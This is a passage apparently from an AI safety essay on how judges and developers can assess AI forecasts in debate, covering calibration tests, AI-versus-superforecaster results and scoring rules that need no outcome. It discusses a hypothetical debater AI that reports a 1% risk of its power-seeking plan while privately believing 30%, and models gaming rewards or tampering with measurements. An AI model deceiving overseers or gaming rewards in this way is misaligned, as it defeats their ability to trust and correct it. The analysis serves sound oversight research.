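An overseer may also learn little about a debater's skill with rare disasters from its average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about even bets and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on each even bet averages 0.125. A forecaster who says 5% for every rare event but lowers the score on the even bets from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

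### Passing the test without knowing anything

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, including how often it rains. Their forecaster plays against an opponent who sees all the past forecasts and chooses each day's weather to spoil the record. Any fixed forecasting rule fails, because the opponent can keep the day dry whenever the rule gives rain a 50% chance or more and make it rain otherwise. A forecaster who chooses partly at random can still become calibrated, because the opponent has to pick the weather before knowing which forecast will be drawn.

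Foster's simpler 1999 proof shows how. Suppose it has rained on 45% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, and on 42% of the days when the forecaster said 50%. The 40% forecasts have been too low and the 50% forecasts too high. The forecaster now picks one of these two numbers at random. Rain would make the record worse if the number is 40% and better if it is 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the expected changes nearly cancel, whatever the weather. The forecaster can always find such a neighbouring pair, or a number that is already about right, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. After enough days, the record looks calibrated to within about the gap between neighbouring numbers.

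A cleverer test has the same problem if it must be fair to every real expert. *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Alvaro Sandroni, 2003) considers tests that examine a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. It shows that if someone who states the true probabilities will pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever happens, by randomising forecasts in a suitable way. The proof treats the test as a zero-sum game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew which probabilities nature was using could do well by stating them, so the minimax theorem guarantees a single random strategy that does as well without knowing them.

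Judges can avoid this problem by using a test that isn't fair in Sandroni's sense. They could require forecasters to beat the base rate by a set margin, which an ignorant forecaster will usually fail to do. Someone who knows the exact odds of a series of coin tosses would also fail. That flaw is acceptable for weather, which people know to be partly predictable. But nobody knows whether an honest expert could pass such a test on politics thirty years ahead.

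### Comparing two forecasters

Debate has two forecasters, which changes the mathematics. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred, and favours the forecaster with the larger product.

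Suppose Alice knows the true probabilities and Bob doesn't. For each of them, take the product of the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. The ratio of Bob's product to Alice's starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 however Bob forecasts, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The ratio tends to fall whenever his forecast differs from the true probability. If the true chance is always 70% and Bob always says 50%, the evidence favours Alice by 20 to 1 after about 36 events on average. Bob can keep up only by forecasting close to the true probabilities on all but a limited number of events, in which case he is no longer ignorant. Randomising his forecasts doesn't help, because the test now compares him with someone who knows the true probabilities.

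This would help a judge decide whom to believe about questions that resolve soon, such as a crux. It fits debate well, since the debaters already compete for a fixed reward. But one debater can win just by being less bad, even if neither knows much. If the debaters are copies of one model, they will give much the same forecasts and the ratio will stay near 1. Bob also mustn't see Alice's forecasts before he gives his own, or he can copy them. In Foresight Arena, a forecasting contest for AI agents, each agent has to commit to its forecasts by submitting a scrambled version of them before anyone reveals theirs.

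A judge who simply adopts the better forecaster's number may lose useful information from the other forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four fairly small language models on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Yet combining the models with the existing forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%. The models helped more where few people had traded or forecast. The benefit of adding a model roughly halved if it was shown the existing forecast first.

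### AI forecasters against people and markets

In mid-2025, AI models were still clearly worse than the best human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. This appears better than the 0.149 a human crowd scored on other questions, but it was significantly worse than the score of a group of experts.

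The gap has since almost closed. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a negative score means the professionals did better. The sum of these scores is 100 times the logarithm of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's ratio. The averages below come from Metaculus and from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

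| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance. Human professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots does not always improve the score. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus competition that August.

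The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test shows similar results. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points. By July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments between different sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for the autumn.

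Neither people nor machines have clearly beaten prediction markets. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied it, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The superforecasters' advantage over the market was 0.0173 Brier points, on only 57 resolved questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it takes about 350 forecasts to reliably detect an edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 to detect one of 0.01.

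The models that ForecastBench runs itself scored a median of 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71. If Alice could see market prices when she earned her good record, Bob can fairly ask what she added to them. She will probably have no such price for a forecast for 2100.

### Leaked outcomes and other errors

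The questions in the Metaculus contests are about events that haven't happened yet. Many other evaluations use backtesting, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, supposedly without access to the outcomes. This is much faster, but Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the outcomes can leak to the model.

The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal the answers. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a researcher uses that question in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have resolved before 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way. Questions written from news articles have a related bias, because newspapers seldom report that something did not happen.

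Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the winner of that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can mislead, because today's ranking reflects what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently features the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19.

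A model may also have information about events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, at first denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting. A model can also copy human forecasts from its training data or from the web. If it does, concluding that it matches human forecasters is circular.

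Paleka and colleagues don't show that these errors changed any study's conclusion, but Bob can check Alice's record for them. He can ask whether she made the forecasts before the events, what she could look up, and whether anyone chose the questions after learning the answers.

### From next month to the next century

Even if Alice's record passes all these checks, it will consist almost entirely of short-range forecasts. Lu's questions resolved 38 days after the forecast on average, and those in Metaculus's spring contest resolved within months. No current model has a record of ten-year forecasts, and any model that had one would be ten years out of date. The record may also give a false impression of the model's long-range forecasts if training rewarded them differently from short-range ones, as in Arun's story about Requiem.

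Some evidence suggests that calibration carries over between subjects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found that training a small model on forecasting questions also improved its calibration on several unrelated benchmarks. But the form of the question matters. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents forecast 330 events from January to March 2026 without giving them a list of possible answers. The best agent, which used GPT 5.5, put the most probability on the correct answer only 25% of the time. In 27% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, it had given that answer at least a 50% chance. Several other agents scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts. A good record on yes-or-no questions is therefore weak support for a forecast that requires a debater to come up with the possible answers itself.

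The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from human forecasters. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with distance on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range. This gives Alice some support, because it suggests that a short-range advantage can be a sign of lasting skill. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and the result may not hold for subjects that change quickly.

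Months of argument in the persuasion tournament barely changed anyone's mind, and short-range scores did not settle whom to believe either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the superforecasters and the experts about equally accurate, though their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. Single questions can favour one side more clearly. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). By Al-Najjar and Weinstein's method, that result favours the experts by almost 4 to 1. A judge should discount it somewhat, because people remember this question for its surprising answer.

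Even in short-range forecasts, a good record on one subject can fail to carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

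The sensible habit of favouring the status quo may explain part of this. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters have this habit because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring contest resolved "no", so the habit helps there, but it does harm when change is unusually fast. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

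Todd's misses are correlated, since faster progress in AI than expected would make nearly all the forecasts too low at once. They are better evidence of one large mistake than of a general lack of skill. An overseer still has reason to worry about this kind of mistake, because a claim about 2100 may also depend on one trend that nobody can yet judge.

### One lie in a thousand forecasts

A track record is much better evidence of how well Alice can forecast when she tries than of whether she is trying now. Suppose that, as in Barnes's example, Alice proposes a plan that might give her a great deal of power. She privately puts this danger at 30% but says 1%. Her thousand earlier forecasts were all honest, and most were about things like elections and petrol prices, where she gained nothing by lying.

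If the true chance is 30%, her dishonest 1% forecast adds an expected 0.29² = 0.084 to her Brier score for that question, or 0.00008 to her average over about a thousand forecasts. If she correctly gave each of a thousand independent events a 70% chance, luck alone would typically move her average by about 0.006, some 70 times as much. Even if the danger came about, the 1% forecast would raise her average by only about 0.001. Until the claim is resolved, the forecast doesn't affect her score.

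Scoring high-stakes forecasts separately would stop honest forecasts on other questions from hiding the lie, but few high-stakes forecasts resolve in time to be useful. Developers could instead mix in questions that look equally important but resolve within weeks. Alice might still recognise the claims that nobody can check soon, since a question about 2060 has the date in it.

Bob has a better chance if he can question copies of Alice that don't know about the plan. He could ask them how likely a system with the powers the plan grants would be to escape its developers' control. If they keep saying 30%, he can quote their answers to the judge against Alice's 1%. This works only if the copies don't realise what the answer is for.

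## Scoring a forecast against a later opinion

Some proposals would score a forecast like Alice's 1% before it resolves, by comparing it with another opinion instead of the outcome. That opinion can be her own forecast a month later, an estimate from other forecasters, or the judge's final belief.

### Recursive forecasting

Arun's remedy for the imagined model Requiem is to replace one distant forecast with a chain of short-term ones. On 7 August 2032, the developers ask Requiem what it will answer on 7 September, when they will ask it to predict its 7 October forecast of the election. In October they ask who will win. The developers reward each answer a month after it is given. They compare the August and September answers with the following month's answer, and the October answer with the election result. With invented numbers for the incumbent's chance of winning, the chain might go as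 follows.

| Date | Requiem predicts | Forecast | Compared with | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | its September forecast | 60% | 70% | 0.01 |
| 7 September | its October forecast | 70% | 64% | 0.0036 |
| 7 October | the result | 64% | the incumbent wins (100%) | 0.13 |

Suppose that in August Requiem is waiting for job figures that are equally likely to be good or bad. Its September forecast will be 70% if they are good and 50% if they are bad. An August forecast of q has an expected penalty of 0.01 + (q − 0.6)², which is smallest at 60%, the average of the two possible September forecasts. This is also Requiem's current probability that the incumbent will win, for the same reason that Alice's forecasts after a crux had to average out to her forecast today. Requiem's forecast should move by ten points in September, and is equally likely to go up or down.

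The September forecast is a good target only if it is honest. In October, Requiem does best by stating its true probability, because the developers will compare that answer with the result. In September it therefore expects its October forecast to be honest, and in August it expects the same of its September forecast. Arun adds that if Requiem could foresee a mistake by its later self, the later self would have a reason to avoid it. This assumes that the later self can spot the mistake equally well.

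The chain resembles temporal-difference learning, a family of training methods that adjust an estimate towards a later estimate without waiting for the final result. The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September one. The reward r along the way is zero, γ is 1 because later results count in full, and α sets the size of each correction. If α is 0.1, training moves the August answer from 60% to 61%. Such methods can learn from fewer examples because a later forecast usually varies less than an outcome. The September forecast differs from its average by 10 points, while the result typically differs from its own by about 49. If Requiem wrongly said 65% in August, detecting the error would take about 24 times as many election results as honest September forecasts. But Arun mainly hopes that explaining the scheme will give a capable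 model a reason to report what it already expects, perhaps even before any training.

### What the chain depends on

The developers need an outcome they can trust, and they must still control the rewards when it arrives. Arun gives a forecast of AI takeover as an example of how this could fail. A model might reason that misaligned AI systems would control the rewards after a takeover, and so give whatever answer those systems would reward. This is a problem because an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the kind of event that would need a long chain.

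Measurements can also mislead while the developers are in control. Suppose they ask a model which method of checking AI systems for bad behaviour will work best, and judge its answer by testing each method on other models deliberately trained to misbehave. The model they asked can then score well by recommending a method that does well on those test models, even if it would miss real misbehaviour.

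The forecast must have little effect on the event it predicts, whereas a published election forecast might affect the result. Developers also shouldn't train another system to obtain favourable forecasts, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements. The model also has to believe the comparison will take place. If it suspects a test, it may return to answers that merely look good. Arun therefore wants developers to build a record of keeping their promises to models.

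A bias can grow along the chain. Suppose the evidence supports 60% throughout, but Requiem's preference for sounding optimistic about the incumbent adds three points to every answer. In October it says 63%. In September it predicts that October answer and adds three points, giving 66%. In August it does the same and says 69%. An error caused by a lack of skill at forecasting elections would enter only once, at the October link. With yearly links from 2026 to 2100, a bias of half a point per link would turn a 10% forecast into 47%. According to Arun, a preference like this adds up steadily if the reward is a Brier score but compounds exponentially if it is a logarithmic score.

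Training should correct some of this, because a forecast that is biased upward tends to be revised down at the next link. Bob can look for the same pattern in Alice's past forecasts. If her monthly revisions typically have a spread of ten points, he needs about 70 independent questions to detect a three-point drift as reliably as in the earlier test of her 90% forecasts. A drift would reveal a fault in her forecasting before any of the events occurred. Forecasts about AI would make a poor test, because their errors tend to be correlated.

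A commenter on *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a similar idea for a market about 2050, in which each year's forecast would predict the next year's. That chain still ends in an outcome, whereas no observation would ever settle a counterfactual. Developers could ask a model every year how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a national mask mandate, and compare each answer with the next. But a model that said 100,000 every time would score perfectly, and so would one that always said 300,000. A conditional forecast has the same problem if its condition fails.

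### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring does not require an outcome. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate, and reward each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. If the other team is careful and has the same information, a forecaster's best guess about its median is also their best guess about the truth.

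Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can't by itself ensure that any of them is careful. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If everyone knows that one of the three always does serious modelling, and that anyone who does it gets the same answer, then only 500 million remains stable. So the method relies on knowing that some forecasters are conscientious.

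It also discourages people from using information the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. This helps with obscure articles but not with Alice's private knowledge of her plan. If she alone knows why the plan is 30% likely to give her a great deal of power, and the other team forecasts 1%, she lowers her score by reporting 30%.

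Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as oil prices, the weather and vaccinations, which all resolved on 30 June. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group competed for a prize for accuracy, another competed for a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a random prize draw. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the prize-draw group. Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both worked better than a randomly awarded prize. On a second measure, which covered whole ranges of possible values, the panel-matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

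This is good evidence that people forecast carefully when they have to match a reliable panel. It is weaker evidence about a closed circle of forecasters, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing on accuracy.

A second study came closer to scoring forecasts only against each other. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 policies, and earned bonuses for matching each other. Their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts of total deaths were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the count was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. The typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths in 2021. Because the bonuses rewarded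 agreement, a forecaster who privately expected 317,000 would have earned more by saying 110,000.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported a forecast that differed from their exact belief, by about 15% on average. Seven also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

*The forecasting proficiency test*, an article on measuring forecasting skill, suggests that comparing people's forecasts can still help to identify good forecasters early. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a method that scores resolved forecasts against outcomes and unresolved forecasts against other people's. In data from two past tournaments, the method's scores predicted people's eventual accuracy better than their track records at the time did. The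 comparisons were very informative in one tournament and barely informative in the other, and the method's advantage shrank as more questions resolved.

### Markets that settle themselves

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out without observing the event. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the forecast was m before Alice arrived, she changes it to q, and the final forecast is r, she earns

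r log(q/m) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − m)).

If she moves the forecast from 50% to 60% and it ends at 70%, she earns 0.061. If it ends back at 50%, she loses 0.020.

Paying forecasters only for agreeing with a later one would not make them honest. Under a logarithmic score, two people who agree on 90% each get −0.33, while two who agree on 50% get −0.69. Alice would therefore gain by pushing the later forecaster towards certainty. Hiding her forecast would prevent this but give her a reason to hedge towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by placing enough forecasters with new information between Alice and the final forecast. Her influence on the final forecast shrinks exponentially with their number, so her best prediction of it approaches her honest probability.

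The proof assumes that everyone is rational, indifferent to risk and starts from the same prior, and that everyone knows this. Each forecaster's information must also be neither too weak nor too strong, and independent of the others' information once the true answer is fixed. Under these conditions, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly if the others do. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast or earns more than the flat fees, which makes lazy agreement less attractive than under reciprocal scoring. But copies of one AI model have learned from the same data, so the independence assumption seems a poor fit for them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also points out that the last trader is extremely powerful, and that the argument for honesty depends on that trader behaving properly.

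Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design, and earlier tests of similar markets are only mildly encouraging. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, found that such markets were practically as accurate on average as ordinary ones. He suggests that people take the question at face value and bet on what they think is true. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, however, participants were guessing the share of black balls in an urn for play money, and few passed a test on the rules. They may have taken the question at face value because they hadn't noticed that the true answer wouldn't settle the market. The review also describes a 2012 experiment with 78 people in which self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one. None of the self-resolving markets beat chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants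 may have had no useful information to trade on.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes settling a play-money market by a random draw, so that a final price of 70% gives "yes" a 70% chance of winning. It argues, without a full formal proof, that participants would share what they know and trade as if the true answer decided the result. An AI trained for reward might be less inclined than a person to answer the question as asked.

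### Predicting what the judge will believe

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) adapts debate so that one model predicts what the judge will believe at the end, and a second model, the adversary, looks for arguments that would change that prediction. The adversary gets a larger reward the further the prediction moves, in either direction. The two take turns until the prediction settles. After reading all the arguments, the judge gives a probability, and the developers score each of the first model's earlier predictions against it.

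Suppose the predictor initially gives a 55% chance that rentosertib will be approved by 2030. The adversary cites the improvement in lung capacity in the earlier trial, and the prediction rises to 70%. The adversary then points out that each group had only about 18 patients, and the prediction falls to 50%. If no further argument changes the prediction and the judge also ends at 50%, the predictor would have done better to start there. With training, the predictor learns to anticipate the arguments, and the adversary has little left to gain. The developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions directly.

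Here, a single adversary replaces both debaters and argues for whichever side will move the prediction. It must optimize only for its immediate reward, or it could earn more by releasing its evidence in small pieces. Hubinger also proposes letting the adversary question stored earlier versions of itself. If it had moved the prediction with a lie, exposing the lie would move the prediction back and earn it another reward.

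Because the target is a belief, the method works equally well for questions about an election, the year 2100 or a counterfactual. But the judge must still decide how strongly the facts support the forecast. A commenter on the post objected that the judge must reach the right answer from the arguments shown, whereas in debate the judge can rely on the contest between the debaters to test far more reasoning than anyone reads. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones, in which case an excellent predictor of the judge's belief would give the wrong answer. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) presents market making as replacing a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives. That seems too generous to Hubinger's version, in which the equilibrium is whatever belief the arguments persuade the judge to hold.

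### Truth, agreement and persuasion

| Method | What the developers compare the forecast with | What earns the reward | Needs an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The outcome | Truth | Yes |
| Recursive forecasting | The model's next forecast, and finally the outcome | Agreement at each link, truth at the last | Yes, at the end |
| Reciprocal scoring | The other team's median | Agreement | No |
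| Self-resolving market | The final forecast | Agreement with someone who has seen more | No |
| Market making | The judge's final belief | Predicting persuasion (predictor) or persuading (adversary) | No |

Suppose the evidence gives rentosertib a 40% chance of approval by 2030, but every copy of a model has learned from optimistic company announcements to forecast 70%. Two teams of copies would match each other and get perfect reciprocal scores. In a self-resolving market that stood at 70%, a forecaster who moved the price to 40% would lose 0.18 when the last copy moved it back. A judge who had read the same announcements might also settle on 70%, and the predictor would learn to predict 70%. In recursive forecasting, every link before the last could score perfectly. The last link would add an average penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 for the error, but only once the drug was approved or 2030 ended.

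If Bob knows that 40% is right, his prospects depend on whether he can explain why. Market making would reward an adversary for presenting Bob's reason if it changed the judge's mind. Reciprocal scoring would penalise Bob for forecasting 40%, even if his reason was convincing, unless the other team had found it too.

Developers could reduce the reward for shared error by scoring forecasts on a random selection of questions against real outcomes, without telling the forecasters in advance which questions. Forecasters would then have a reason to be accurate on every question that might be selected. This incentive would not extend to counterfactuals, because forecasters would know that these have no real outcomes and can't be selected.

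## Debating a probability instead of a verdict

Most of these methods compare a forecast with another number without examining the reasons behind the forecast. Debaters could instead argue about the probability itself, and a judge would decide whether a stated figure is too high or too low.

### Stated confidence and graded scores

In the original debate game, Bob wins if he exposes a flaw in any one of Alice's points. This rule keeps debates short, but it works badly when Alice's case combines several pieces of weak evidence. Suppose she supports a 70% forecast for the incumbent with five economic indicators, each of which has picked the winner in about two elections out of three. Bob can win by citing one election that an indicator got wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point. Alice would then claim only that each indicator is right about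 two times in three, and Bob would have to show that an indicator's record is worse than that. Irving and colleagues want experiments before anyone relies on such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

They also suggested graded scores from −1 to 1, which would discourage misleading gambles. Suppose Alice would score −0.2 if she finished honestly. A misleading argument has a 30% chance of raising her score to 0.1, but if Bob exposes it, she will score −0.8. If only winning counts, she should try it, because finishing honestly guarantees a loss. With graded scores, the misleading argument would give her an average of 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.53, which is worse than −0.2, so she should stay honest.

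It is unclear how to get such scores from people. Irving and colleagues mention that noisy yes-or-no verdicts could be used instead. If seven of ten judges side with Alice, her average score is 0.4. But this average measures how much the judges disagree, which can be very different from how likely the event is. If ten judges all think the incumbent has a 70% chance, they will all side with the debater who says yes, and the average will be 1.

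Even with both suggestions in place, the judge still needs some way to check whether a stated probability is right.

### Testing one step by repeated sampling

For some processes that involve chance, the judge can check a probability by running part of the process many times. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, built a protocol around this idea. It also stops a dishonest Alice from choosing a run of lucky events, the problem that the 2018 paper had left open. Each step goes as follows:

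1. Alice states the probability that the next event happens, given everything so far.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two and drop any whole number. The event happens if the result is no larger than Alice's probability.
3. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then samples that one step many times. Alice wins if the frequency is close to her number, and Bob wins if it isn't.

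If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the final step decides it. Suppose Alice says 90% and the two debaters pick the random numbers 0.62 and 0.75. These add up to 1.37, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.37. This is below 0.9, so the event happens. The result is random as long as at least one debater honestly picks a random number.

The number of samples depends on how sensitive the process is to small errors. Let K be a number such that, if no step's probability is off by more than δ, the final probability is off by at most Kδ. Set d to 150K, rounded up. The judge draws

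192 × d² × ln 100

samples and accepts Alice's probability if it is within 1/(4d) of the observed frequency. For K = 1, d is 150, so the judge needs about 19.9 million samples and allows an error of 0.17 percentage points. For a scenario of twenty steps that must all go well, K is 20 and the judge needs about 8 billion.

These constants come from a proof, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how much work a practical test would take. A rougher test still needs many repetitions. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 530 cases, by the formula used earlier for track records.

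In return, the judge examines only one step, however long the process is. The honest side wins at least three times in five, and developers can raise that rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The theorem applies only when the process gives a yes more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time, so it gives no guarantee for a dispute like the one over rentosertib, where Alice says 70% and Bob says 40%.

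In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the samples are human opinions. A researcher asks a model to review studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to leave out any study with a clear flaw. Alice leaves one out and gives a ¾ probability that a person would agree that it has a clear flaw. If Bob stops the debate there, human raters read the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them agree with her. This test is sensible because the instruction depends on what a person would consider a clear flaw.

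The November 2032 election will happen only once. The judge has no samples of it in August and will have just one in November, either a win or a loss. A judge who compared Alice's 70% with that single result would find it off by 30 or 70 points and reject it whoever won.

The judge could instead sample past elections, human raters or a simulation, but each would test a different claim from the one Alice made. If incumbents won 14 of 20 past elections, their estimated win rate would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Asking human raters would measure how many people expect the incumbent to win. A simulation can run a billion times, but it would only show what its builders' assumptions imply.

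Another drawback of the protocol, even for processes the judge can sample, is that Alice has to write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a later protocol in which the debaters go into only a small part of the argument. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

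1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, with a rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A random draw at Bob's probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and Alice's rule turns these into a result for the whole claim. She gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
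5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 for it.
6. When the claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Alice's reward in each round is

w × s × (result − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim, the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w grows by a fixed factor each round, up to 1 in the last. She also receives a small starting reward if a random draw at Bob's opening probability matches her answer. Bob receives the opposite of her total.

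The protocol is a response to obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find. For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges that are equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that each range contains none. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to attack one of them, and nine times in ten he picks a true one and loses.

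As the estimator, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, Bob was 0.1 too low and she gains that amount. If it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also scores zero on average. If she splits the range into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each of those claims a probability of 99%, and she is no better off.

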